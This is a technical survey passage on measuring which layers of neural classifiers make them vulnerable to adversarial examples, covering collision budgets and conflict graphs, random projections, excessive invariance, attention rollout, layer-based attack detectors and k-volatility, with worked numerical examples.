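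Siddiqui and Breuel used t-SNE to map activations from ResNet-50 at 100 random positions in each of 1,000 images. In an ordinary network, the clean and attacked activations had noticeably different distributions after the first of four blocks and barely overlapped after the fourth. In an adversarially trained network, the two distributions were much closer. Although t-SNE introduces distortions, the maps suggest that an attack can change early activations considerably in a network whose early probes would still give the right class.

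Bakiskan and colleagues' first row reports a test that the probes lack. They trained the back part to resist attacks and then attacked the combined network again. The activations after five ordinary convolutions still contained enough reliable information for 43.1% accuracy, but those after ten allowed only 17.5%. The shorter back part doesn't explain this drop, because retraining the same layers on top of an adversarially trained front part gave 47.3%. The ordinary front part must therefore have made the classes harder to separate under attack. In the extreme case, it would map perturbed images from two classes to the same activations, and no back part could then tell them apart.

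How important a layer seems can depend heavily on whether the other layers can adapt, as the ResNet's first convolution shows. When Bakiskan and colleagues retrained only that layer of a robust network on clean images, accuracy under attack fell from 48.4% to 14.1%, which makes the layer look crucial. But when they froze an ordinary first convolution and trained all the other layers adversarially, the network reached 47.6% under attack.

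## Inputs that a layer can no longer tell apart

A layer that responds too little to its input can weaken a network as much as one that responds too much. Suppose an attacker can slightly alter a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 7 so that they collide, meaning that some layer produces exactly the same activations for both. The layers after it then receive the same input for both pictures, so the network has to give the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of them.

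Partial retraining shows only what one back part learned to do with a layer's activations, and a better-trained one might do more. A collision limits every possible back part, because none can distinguish two inputs that produce the same activations. *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao, 2023) uses this limit to compare layers.

### The smallest budget that produces a collision

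Take two inputs, u and v, from different classes. The attacker may change both, and the collision budget is the smallest limit on the two changes that still lets the layer's activations coincide:

ε(u, v) = the minimum of max(‖ũ − u‖, ‖ṽ − v‖) over all ũ and ṽ with F(ũ) = F(ṽ).

If the front part F never maps two different inputs to the same activations, the attacker has to make the inputs themselves identical. Moving both to their midpoint requires the smallest L2 budget, so the collision budget is half the distance between them.

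In the two-input network, suppose (0, 0) and (2, 0) belong to different classes. They are 2 apart, so an attacker who can alter both needs a budget of 1 to make them coincide in input space. The attacker needs the same budget at layer 1, which computes (3·x1, 0.5·x2), because those two numbers determine the input. The output, 0.3·x1 + 1·x2, is a single number, 0 for one input and 0.6 for the other. The attacker can bring both outputs to 0.3 by moving each input a distance of 0.287. The altered inputs, (0.083, 0.275) and (1.917, −0.275), are still 1.92 apart, but nothing computed from the output can distinguish them. For any budget from 0.287 up to 1, the last layer is therefore what allows the attacker to make the two inputs indistinguishable.

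The collision budget never increases with depth, since two runs that coincide at a split point coincide everywhere after it. It is also better than displacement and the Jacobian for identifying which layer is responsible, because it doesn't depend on how units are scaled. If we make layer 1's second unit ten times as large and divide its output weight by ten, the budgets are still 1 and 0.287.

The distance between two clean activations does not determine the budget. Bhagoji and colleagues illustrate this with a layer that outputs only the angle of a two-dimensional input. The output is 0 for both (1, 0) and (10, 0), but a step of length 0.5 can change the angle of the first by up to 30 degrees and that of the second by less than 3.

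### From collisions to a limit on every back part

Bhagoji and colleagues combine the pairs in a dataset into a conflict graph, which has one point for each training example and a line between two examples of different classes whenever their collision budget is within the attacker's budget.

Each line constrains the classifier. At the shared activations, the probabilities it gives to the two classes add up to 1, and the attacker can push either example there. If q is the probability of the right class that an example keeps under the worst attack, then

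q(u) + q(v) ≤ 1

for every connected pair. Bhagoji and colleagues proved the converse too: some function of the layer's activations achieves any set of probabilities that respects these limits. The lowest possible loss is therefore the minimum of the average of −ln q over all such sets.

For a single colliding pair, the best choice is to give each picture's correct label a probability of 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69, no better than guessing. If one picture of a 3 collides with three pictures of a 7, the best probabilities for the correct labels are 0.25 for the 3 and 0.75 for each 7, and the average loss is 0.56. A classifier that minimizes the number of mistakes would get only the 3 wrong, or one picture in four. With two separate pairs, it would get two in four wrong, even though there are two collisions instead of three. The minimum error therefore depends on how the collisions are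 arranged as well as how many there are.

The bound applies to a fixed list of examples, which the ideal back part may memorise. A real classifier also has to handle new pictures, so its loss under attack will usually be higher than the bound. A low bound therefore does not show that a layer is robust in practice.

### Finding collisions in linear and ReLU layers

For a linear layer, F(x) = Lx + k, there is an exact formula. The attacker can always do as well as possible by moving the two inputs by equal and opposite steps, so that both produce the activations of the midpoint. Under an L2 budget, this gives

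ε(u, v) = ½‖Vᵀ(v − u)‖,

where the columns of V are the input directions that L stretches by a singular value above zero. The layer ignores all other directions, so the attacker doesn't have to close the gap between the inputs along them. At the small network's output, V is the single direction (0.287, 0.958). The difference (2, 0) has a component of 0.575 along it, and half of that is 0.287. The sizes of the singular values don't appear in the formula, only which of them are zero.

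ReLU layers need a search, because different inputs switch on different units. While the pattern of active units stays fixed, the layer is linear, and standard software can find the smallest budget exactly. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore move from pattern to pattern:

1. Start with the pattern at the midpoint of u and v, where a collision always exists.
2. Find the smallest collision budget for that pattern.
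3. If a unit sits exactly at its switching point in both runs, and the solution shows that crossing this point in both would lower the budget, switch the unit and return to step 2.
4. Stop when there is no such unit or the budget no longer falls.

In networks with several layers, the two runs may have different patterns in earlier layers, but the patterns must match in the last one.

In one of the paper's examples, two ReLUs compute max(0, x1) and max(0, x2), and the inputs are (1, 4) and (9, −5). The collision budget in input space is 6.02. At the midpoint, (5, −0.5), only the first unit is on. Under this activation pattern, the inputs collide if their first coordinates match and neither second coordinate is positive. The best solution moves the inputs to (4, 0) and (4, −5), a distance of 5 each. The search stops there because the second unit is at its switching point for only one of the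 two inputs. The budget falls from 6.02 to 5 because the second ReLU maps both 0 and −5 to 0.

The search can also stop too early. For the inputs (0, 2) and (10, −1), both units are on at the midpoint, and the search stops there with a budget of 5.22. A budget of 5.20 is enough if the second unit is off, because (4.8, 0) and (4.8, −1) then collide. Such errors make the bound on the loss too low, never too high, because every collision that the search reports is real. Bhagoji and colleagues also tried adapting Auto-PGD, the attack that Coppola and Lee used in their swapping experiments, but it was far less effective at finding collisions.

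### Results on digits and clothing

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to two-class problems from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), with L2 budgets from 2 to 6. A budget of 2 is enough to turn four pixels from black to white, and a budget of 6 is enough to turn 36. Their main network took in 784 pixels and had fully connected layers of 300, 200 and 2 units, with ReLUs after the first two layers.

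The first linear layer raised the lowest achievable loss above its value in input space in both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, as we would expect from the formula. A layer with 300 units is insensitive to at least 484 of the 784 input directions, and if its weights were random, it would reduce a typical pair's collision budget to about √(300/784), or 62%, of the budget in input space. The first set of ReLUs raised the loss considerably more. The second linear layer, which shrinks 300 numbers to 200, added little. The second ReLUs had a measurable effect, mainly in the ordinary network.

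When Bhagoji and colleagues halved the widths of the layers, and then halved them again, the achievable robustness fell each time. In a convolutional network, the first convolution did not lower it. Its 20 feature maps had many more activations than the image has pixels, so the layer did not have to discard anything.

The training method also affected robustness. Ordinary training gave the least robust linear layers. Adversarial training improved them, and larger training budgets generally helped more, with diminishing returns, although some layers trained with a large budget were less robust than layers trained with a smaller one. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, produced a noticeably different first linear layer from the standard method and was somewhat less robust at certain layers. The difference had largely disappeared by the second ReLUs.

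These are small models. The search slows as the number of ReLUs grows, and Bhagoji and colleagues say it would have to be considerably faster to work on networks built for ImageNet. It can't handle attention, so it can't be used on transformers.

### Does discarding dimensions make a network fragile?

Bhagoji and colleagues advise against letting any layer have a lower effective dimension than the input. Two later experiments support this advice. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers* (2025) enlarged the input images, or changed the stride of the steps that shrink the feature maps, in networks such as AlexNet and ResNet-18. Accuracy improved on clean images and under attack.

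In the other experiment, *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) made the input smaller by putting a principal component analysis (PCA) step in front of the network. This step keeps only the directions in which the training images vary most. The paper widened the layers after it to make up for the lost capacity. Adversarially trained models still lost a good deal of accuracy compared with ordinarily trained ones, both with and without an attack.

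*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) proposes reducing dimensions as a defence. It compares ordinary PCA with a sparse version, in which each direction uses only a few pixels. Accuracy fell more gradually under attack with the sparse version, which shows that some reductions are better than others. The collision formula also implies this, because a reduction is harmless if the two classes don't differ in the directions it discards.

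A reduction can never improve the best possible classifier, because any classifier for the reduced data can be used on the full data by applying the reduction first. But training seldom finds the best possible classifier, and a reduction may prevent it from finding a bad one.

Keeping every dimension does not guarantee robustness either. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) varied the width of a bottleneck in image transformers trained on CIFAR-10. Narrowing it to a fifth of its widest setting cut accuracy on images with blur, noise or weather effects from 77.2% to 50.2%. Accuracy under adversarial attack was low at every width, so something other than lost dimensions must have made the widest model fragile.

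### Layers that lose no information

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, Wang and Cullina (2026) point out a weakness of the collision method itself. If a front part maps different inputs to different activations, its collision budgets are the same as in input space, and the method rates it as perfectly robust because later layers could undo whatever it did. A layer that encrypted the image would get a perfect score, even though no ordinary back part could learn to classify its output. The method attributes all loss of robustness to layers that reduce dimensions.

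In convolutional networks, this leaves little to measure, because intermediate layers usually have many more activations than the image has values, as the first layer of ResNet-20 does. The score can also depend on a trivial design choice. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small number, such as 0.01, instead of setting them to zero. Bhagoji and colleagues note that a leaky ReLU causes no additional collisions, because its input can be recovered exactly. Replacing ReLUs with leaky ReLUs would therefore remove the harm that the method attributes to ReLUs, however small the multiplier.

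Wang and Cullina propose applying a random linear projection to the layer's output, reducing it to fewer dimensions, and looking for inputs that collide after the projection. Each projected number is a randomly weighted sum of all the layer's activations. Two inputs that the layer separates only slightly will often collide after the projection, while inputs that it separates widely are more likely to remain distinct.

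For example, in the two-input network, the projection reduces layer 1 to one number, with weights in a random direction. The table gives the median collision budget over all directions. The second pair of inputs differs in x2 instead of x1.

| What the back part receives | (0, 0) and (2, 0) | (0, 0) and (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both units of layer 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A random projection of the input itself | 0.71 | 0.71 |
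| A random projection of layer 1 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| The same, with unit 2 ten times as large | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| The network's actual output | 0.29 | 0.96 |

The plain method gives 1 everywhere in layer 1, which discards nothing. The projection shows that the layer still emphasises differences in x1 and makes differences in x2 easy to lose.

But the projection assumes that the later layers read the activations in uniformly random directions. The small network's back part gives the second unit twenty times the weight of the first, so the projection gets the order of the two pairs wrong. A related problem, shown in the fourth row, is that rescaling unit 2 changes the projected budgets a great deal, although it had no effect on the original method's results. The projection gives up that advantage so that it can be used on layers that lose no information.

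Projecting the activations also removes the guarantee. If two inputs collide after the projection, a back part that receives only the projected activations can't tell them apart, but the real back part receives all the activations and may still be able to. The resulting loss can be used to compare layers, but it is no longer a lower limit on the loss the network could achieve.

The number of dimensions, k, also affects the score. If a layer preserved all distances in an input with d values, a random projection would shrink a typical collision budget to about √(k/d) of its original size. For a CIFAR-10 image and 100 dimensions, that is 18%. Two layers can therefore be compared only at the same k, and projecting the input itself gives a baseline for both. A linear layer that loses no information would still lose none after a random projection to d dimensions, so k must be less than d.

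### Changes that a network should notice

In a conflict graph, both altered pictures keep their original labels. This assumes that a change within the budget never alters what a picture shows. A large enough change does alter what the picture shows, and a network that ignores such a change is making a mistake.

Jacobsen and colleagues called this excessive invariance in 2019. They looked for inputs that a person would put in different classes but that gave the same activations at a chosen layer, with no limit on the size of the change. Using networks that can be run backwards, they combined the class scores from one image with all the remaining final activations from another, then computed the image that would produce this combination. The result looked like the second image, but the network classified it as the first. Although the network as a whole had lost no information, its few class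 scores were unaffected by almost everything a person would use to classify the image.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, added a limit on how much a picture could change, because without one an attacker could pick any picture that the network already misclassifies. They also looked only at the final prediction. To change what a digit shows while altering the picture as little as possible, they took pictures of other digits, shifted or rotated them slightly, and chose the one closest to the original. People then labelled the new pictures. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5, but an overly invariant model still classified it as a 3.

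Networks trained to resist small perturbations did worse on these pictures than undefended networks did, and the more robust they were, the more often they disagreed with people. In the most striking case, a model's answer was correct for 87% of test digits and mathematically guaranteed to stay the same if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model agreed with people on 60% of the pictures that Tramèr and colleagues generated automatically within that limit, and on 12% of the pictures they made by hand. It kept its original answer, as guaranteed, even though the right answer had changed.

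A budget of 0.4 is extreme, since at 0.5 an attacker can turn any two pictures into the same uniform grey. But Tramèr and colleagues also found the effect in models trained to resist changes below 0.1. They attribute it to using a norm to decide which changes are small. In one of their ImageNet examples, a perturbation with an L2 length of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, and random noise can have the same length. If the budget is smaller than the smallest change that really alters the class, the network may remain too sensitive to irrelevant changes larger than the budget, while a larger budget requires the network to ignore some changes that matter. A distance that avoided both problems would solve the classification task, because one could label any new picture by finding the closest labelled example.

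At large budgets, some pairs of training pictures collide in input space, before any layer has processed them, and no change to the network could separate those pairs. In the collision results, therefore, only the loss above the input-space bound is due to a layer.

Feather and colleagues (2023) studied invariance at individual layers using model metamers. They started from noise and adjusted it step by step until a layer's activations closely matched those for a natural image or sound, then asked people what they saw or heard. Metamers from late layers were often unrecognisable to people, even though the model responded to them much as it did to the original. Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than the model did. Other models often failed to recognise them too, which suggests that some of each network's invariances are specific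 to that network rather than required by the task.

A metamer may be nearly as far from the original picture as the noise it was generated from, so it doesn't show that a small perturbation could cause a collision. A layer with unrecognisable metamers may therefore still have large collision budgets for every pair in the dataset.

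## What layer comparisons assume about each layer's influence

A displacement or a gradient, unlike a collision budget, depends on the scale of one layer's activations. Concluding from either measure that layer 3 matters more than layer 30 requires an assumption about how each layer's activations affect the output. Papers often leave this assumption unstated, although some such assumptions are easy to test.

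### Equal shares in attention rollout

In a transformer, the attention block adds its result to the vector that the skip connection, also called the residual connection, carries past it. Anyone who wants to trace a deep vector back to the input tokens has to decide how much of the sum came by each route. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), gives each route half. If A is a layer's table of attention weights, averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix, the layer mixes its tokens according to

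0.5·A + 0.5·I.

Multiplying these matrices over all layers gives each input token's share of each deep vector.

Rollout uses a residual share of 0.5 in each layer, so over 12 layers the path through the residual connections alone keeps 0.5¹², or 0.02%, of a token's original vector. If the true share were 0.9, that path would keep 28%. For a 58-token text with evenly spread attention, rollout would attribute 1.7% of a token's final vector to the token itself, the same to one decimal place as to any other token. With a share of 0.9, it would attribute 29% to the token itself.

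In the derivatives that Brunner and colleagues computed for BERT, a token's own contribution falls from 30.6% after the first layer to 10.7% after the last. If attention were evenly spread, reproducing this fall would require a residual share of about 0.29 in the first layer, 0.85 in each of the next five and 0.94 in each of the last six. These values are rough because shares based on gradient norms don't multiply exactly from layer to layer, but a constant share of 0.5 doesn't come close to matching the measured contributions.

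Later methods measure how much of each vector comes from its own position instead of assuming a fixed share. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, split each vector after the attention block into the part from its own position and the part from other positions, and compared their lengths. In BERT, the part from the vector's own position dominated. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, instead measured how close each token's contribution was to the block's output, then multiplied the resulting shares across layers as rollout does.

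These measured shares are a clear improvement, but they describe how much of a vector came from each token, not how much each component affects the model's answer. A short component can matter more than a long one if the later layers respond to it strongly, as with the second unit of the two-input network.

### Does an attack move the last layer more than the first?

Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025), in *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*, assume that an adversarial example displaces a network's last layer more than its first. They base this conjecture on the attacker's goal, which is to raise the loss as far as possible while changing each input value only slightly. If the loss rises with the largest change in any class probability, the attack maximises the displacement of the last layer. The first layer should barely move because it is next to the input.

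Eight months earlier, Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024) had presented the same inequality as a theorem in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*. In the last step of their proof, they simply stated that a perturbation aligned with the weights grows as it passes through the layers, which is close to what they needed to prove. They were right to downgrade it to a conjecture, because making the last layer's displacement as large as possible doesn't make it larger than the first layer's. A class probability can change by at most 1, whereas a unit in the first layer has no such limit.

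To check the conjecture, they attacked a ResNet-50 with ImageNet pictures and compared its first layer with its feature vector, the layer just before the class scores. They used a normalised displacement,

‖h′ − h‖ / (‖h′‖ + ‖h‖),

where h and h′ are the layer's activations in the clean and perturbed runs. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is about half the relative displacement when the activations keep roughly the same length. The feature vector moved more than the first layer by this measure, as they had expected. But this check covered only two layers of one network, under one kind of attack.

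They also built a detector called Layer Regression, a small network trained only on clean images to predict the feature vector from parts of three earlier layers. If its prediction is far from the actual feature vector, the image is probably an attack. They evaluated it by AUROC, the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across seven attacks, six classifiers and two datasets, Layer Regression averaged 0.98, and the best of six other fast methods averaged 0.64. A method based on a diffusion model did equally well in a smaller test, but took 3 seconds per image instead of 0.0004.

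The choice of early layers made a big difference. These are the AUROCs for two of the attacks on DeiT, an image transformer, with CIFAR-100 pictures:

| Layers used for the prediction | PGD attack | PIF attack |
|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Attention layers 5, 6 and 7 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Attention layers 8, 13 and 17 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Last attention layer | 0.57 | 0.52 |

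Mumcu and Yilmaz explain this as a trade-off. An attack barely changes the first layer, but the feature vector is hard to predict from that layer. The feature vector is easy to predict from the last attention layer, but the attack has already changed that layer, so the prediction changes along with the feature vector.

This explanation suggests that the detector doesn't depend on the conjecture. The network's own layers compute the feature vector exactly from the earlier activations, for attacked images as well as clean ones, so a perfect copy of those layers would have no prediction error and detect nothing. Layer Regression works because its small predictor is cruder than the layers it imitates and responds differently to the attack. That can happen whether or not the attack changes the last layer's output more than the first's. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) also detects attacks from inconsistencies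 within the classifier, using one test for the intermediate layers and another for the final ones.

Most of these tests used attackers who knew the classifier but not the detector. Mumcu and Yilmaz also tried an attack that both raises the classifier's loss and lowers the detector's prediction error. Against an image transformer, this attack reduced the detector's AUROC to about 0.80, even though the detector randomised the order of its inputs to make the attack harder.

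The true AUROC against a determined attacker is probably lower. The measured AUROC was 0.78 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 0.81 with 128/255. It should have fallen, because an attacker with the larger budget can use every perturbation that the smaller one allows. The attack evidently missed stronger perturbations within its budget, and the random ordering may have made its gradients unreliable. Zhang and colleagues solved a similar problem in the multi-resolution defence by averaging gradients over the random noise.

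The test sets also contained only clean images that the classifier got right and attacked images that it got wrong. The scores therefore don't measure how often the detector would wrongly flag a blurred or noisy image that the classifier can still recognise.

### Rescaling a layer without changing the network

The conjecture compares displacements without normalising them, so it depends on each layer's scale, which we can change without changing the network's output.

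The two-input network shows the effect. Starting from the input (1, 1), we take a step of length 1 in the direction that changes the output most. We adjust the output weights each time so that the network still computes the same function:

| Layer 1 computes | Displacement of layer 1 | Relative displacement of layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (3·x1, 0.5·x2) | 0.99 | 32% |
| (30·x1, 5·x2) | 9.9 | 32% |
| (3·x1, 5·x2) | 4.9 | 83% |

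The output moves by 1.04, or 80% of its clean value, in all three versions. In the original network, layer 1 moves slightly less than the output, as the conjecture predicts. In the second version, it moves more than nine times as far as the output, even though both networks produce the same outputs and have the same adversarial examples. If the attack moves the first layer, the same rescaling can turn any ReLU network that satisfies the conjecture into an equivalent one that violates it.

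The original network already violates the conjecture under the L-infinity norm, the norm Mumcu and Yilmaz use to state it. Raising each input by 0.1 changes the first unit of layer 1 by 0.3 but the output by only 0.13.

Rescaling a whole layer doesn't change relative displacement or their normalised measure, because the displacement and the activations grow by the same factor, as they did in the random ReLU networks with large weights. Rescaling a single unit can still change relative displacement. In the third version, where only the second unit is ten times as large, the relative displacement of layer 1 rises from 32% to 83%. This is slightly higher than the output's 80%, so the disturbance seems to shrink with depth instead of growing.

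Most modern networks have normalisation layers, but these don't remove this ambiguity. After normalising each channel, batch normalisation multiplies it by a learned factor, and the next layer's weights can compensate for that factor. Even without it, giving channels equal spread would not give them equal influence on the output.

### Adding up gradients and activations

One remedy is to multiply each activation by the derivative of the output or the loss with respect to that activation, because rescaling a unit doesn't change this product. But to rank layers, researchers still have to combine each layer's thousands of products into one score.

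*Decomposed Trust* scores a layer by the length of its list of products,

a = ‖(∂ℓ/∂h)·h‖,

where ℓ is the loss and h is the layer's activations. Simply adding up the products would often be useless for ranking. In a ReLU network without biases or skip connections, they add up to the same total at every layer. In the two-input network with the input (1, 1), for example, using the output in place of the loss, the products in layer 1 are 0.3 and 1. Their sum is 1.3, which is also the output.

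The length differs between layers partly because it depends on how many units the contributions are spread across. One unit with a product of 1 gives a score of 1, whereas 100 units with products of 0.01 give a score of 0.1, although both sets of products add up to 1. Transformers have skip connections and normalisation, so even the sums can differ between their layers. A score based on length is still biased towards layers whose contributions are concentrated in a few units.

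To find the layers that matter under attack, *Decomposed Trust* computes each layer's score for a clean text and for an adversarially edited version, then takes the absolute difference. But an attack can raise the scores of all layers together. With the usual classification loss, the derivative with respect to the right answer's logit is the answer's probability minus 1. If an attack lowers this probability from 0.99 to 0.01, the derivative becomes 99 times as large, and this increase carries back through every layer. The layer with the largest clean score could show the largest difference even if all the scores grew by the same factor. Dividing each layer's difference by its clean score would avoid this.

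The experiments covered LLaMA-2 models from 2023 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, including versions fine-tuned for mathematics and programming. The embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, ranked first in every model, and the last step of the feed-forward blocks always ranked in the top four. The order of the other components depended on the task. Attention ranked slightly above feed-forward layers for judging the sentiment of film reviews, but generally below them for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

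The embedding layer's first place is hard to interpret. *Decomposed Trust* attributes it to the layer being the first point where an attack can take effect. But the layer might well rank first without any special weakness to attacks, because all information about the text passes through it, while each later component only adds to vectors that the skip connections already carry.

### Checking a ranking by retraining

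A ranking is more convincing if someone has compared it with the result it is supposed to predict. *I-SPLIT* (Cunico, Capogrosso and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison for the practical problem of choosing where to cut a classifier so that a phone can run the front part and a server the back part. To limit the data sent between them, a small additional network compresses the activations at the cut to 10% of their original size. This loses information, so the choice of cut affects accuracy.

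For each layer, they made a Grad-CAM map of the evidence for the correct class, reduced the map to a single number and averaged this number over many images to get the layer's score. They expected the layer with the highest score to be the best place to cut the network. To test this, they cut VGG16 at each candidate layer, retrained it on small pictures from 200 classes and measured its accuracy. The scores tracked the accuracies well. Scoring ten possible cuts took 150 minutes, while retraining the network at all ten took six hours.

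When Cunico and colleagues used plain gradients instead of Grad-CAM, the score grew with depth and predicted accuracy less well. Part of the reason may be that rescaling a channel changes its gradient but not the Grad-CAM map, because Grad-CAM multiplies each channel's average gradient by its activations.

The ranking could also depend on how each map was reduced to one number, which the paper describes as a sum in one place and as an average over pixels in another. The two can give different rankings if the maps differ in size. In VGG16, a map after the second block has 16 times as many positions as one after the fourth, so summing would favour the earlier layer by that factor unless the maps were first enlarged to a common size.

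The differences in accuracy between the cuts were small. Cunico and colleagues showed that these differences persisted across 15 random samples of test images, but this doesn't measure how much the accuracies would change if they retrained the same cut. The compression was also more severe at some cuts than at others. One of the candidate layers in the fourth block has four times as many activations as the pooling layer at the end of that block, so keeping 10% of each leaves four times as many numbers.

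Even with these caveats, this is a better test than most layer rankings get. But the test changes the network's weights, so it shows where a retrained network can best tolerate compression, not which layer of the original network is most sensitive to its input. Cunico and colleagues also found that the best cut depended on which classes the network had to distinguish, so a layer's importance depends partly on the task.

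### Dividing the blame for an error

Some methods not only rank layers but also divide the loss of accuracy among them. Zheng and colleagues did this for the handwritten-digit classifier whose first layer accounted for 47 percentage points of the loss. For each layer, they trained an image generator to turn the layer's activations into a natural-looking digit that the classifier would assign to the same class. They then fed activations from attacked images into the generators and ran the resulting digits through the classifier.

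The idea is that a natural-looking digit no longer contains the adversarial pattern that would mislead the later layers. If the classifier gets the generated digit wrong, the fault should lie in the layers up to the one that supplied the activations. A layer's vulnerability is the drop in accuracy since the previous layer:

| Layer | Ordinary training: accuracy | Drop (points) | Adversarial training: accuracy | Drop (points) |
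|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 52.6% | 47.4 | 95.1% | 4.9 |
| Convolution 2 | 26.3% | 26.3 | 94.0% | 1.1 |
| Convolution 3 | 21.6% | 4.7 | 93.9% | 0.1 |
| Convolution 4 | 9.9% | 11.7 | 92.6% | 1.3 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4.3% | 5.6 | 90.1% | 2.5 |
| Fully connected 2 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 90.0% | 0.1 |
| Fully connected 3 | 3.5% | −0.5 | 89.5% | 0.5 |

In the ordinary network, the drops add up to 96.5 points, the whole loss of accuracy. They would add up to the whole loss whichever layers caused it, because each drop is the difference between two successive accuracies.

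The figure for the first layer also depends on measuring its drop from 100%, which assumes that a generator working directly from the attacked pixels would never make a mistake. If such a generator preserved the right digit only 60% of the time, 40 of the 47.4 points would be due to the generator or the attacked image, not the first layer. The collision method can instead understate a layer's influence because, as Wang and Cullina point out, it never attributes errors to a layer that maps different inputs to different activations.

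A deeper difficulty is that two layers can cause an error together. Suppose a classifier makes a mistake whenever the displacement at its output is greater than 3. An attack starts with a displacement of 1, and each of two layers doubles it, so it is 2 after the first layer and 4 after the second. A method that checks the layers in order finds a displacement below 3 after the first layer, so it attributes the error entirely to the second. But if either layer left the displacement unchanged, it would end at 2 and the classifier would be right, so repairing the first layer would work just as well as repairing the second.

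This is why Zheng and colleagues' experiment with average pooling is more informative than the percentages. It supports their suspicion about max pooling, whether or not the sensitivity can be divided cleanly among the layers.

### Low scores that predict vulnerability

It's tempting to read the highest score in a network as a sign of its weakest layer. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, found evidence against this with a measure they call k-volatility, where k is the number of the layer. For a given example, it is the average over other examples of

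(difference in loss) / (distance between the two examples' activations in layer k).

The score is high if examples with similar activations in the layer have very different losses. It compares ordinary examples, so it needs no perturbed runs. It is closer to a measure of the layer's influence than of its sensitivity, because it relates changes in the layer to changes in the loss.

The score also depends on the scale of a layer's activations. If two film reviews have losses of 0.1 and 2.1 and their activations are 4 apart, the pair contributes 2/4 = 0.5. If the layer's activations were ten times as large, the pair would contribute 0.05. Sun and colleagues acknowledge an extreme case, in which the score falls to zero because the chosen distance measure puts all examples very far apart.

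They fine-tuned seven language models, including versions of BERT, GPT-2 and T5, to judge whether film reviews were positive, then attacked them with TextFooler, which replaces words with similar ones. The average k-volatility over all layers explained 35% of the variation in the number of successful attacks. Model size and type explained 28%, and all three together explained 48%. With only seven models, the 35% is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a relationship at least that strong about 16% of the time.

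In the layer-by-layer analysis, almost all the models had low k-volatility in the late layers, but k-volatility in those layers best predicted which models were vulnerable. These findings are compatible because differences between models at the same depth can be informative even if all the scores at that depth are low. Late layers may have low scores simply because a trained classifier moves positive and negative reviews far apart, which increases the distances in the formula.

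The best depth may have stood out by luck. Sun and colleagues divided the models into nine depth ranges and ran a separate regression for each. If the nine results were independent and no real relationship existed, there would be a 37% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% significance threshold. The true risk is smaller, because neighbouring layers tend to have similar scores. Labiosa and colleagues found a similar mismatch with typos in some models.

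Sun and colleagues also tested the measure by adding a penalty during training on the k-volatility of one randomly chosen layer at a time, choosing some depths more often than others. Accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 47.9% to 75.1% for BERT, from 63.9% to 87.8% for GPT-2 and from 53.9% to 89.3% for T5, and accuracy on unaltered reviews improved slightly. All three models were less robust when the penalty favoured early layers than with the other settings. This fits the finding that late layers matter more for this attack, and is stronger evidence than the correlations among seven models.
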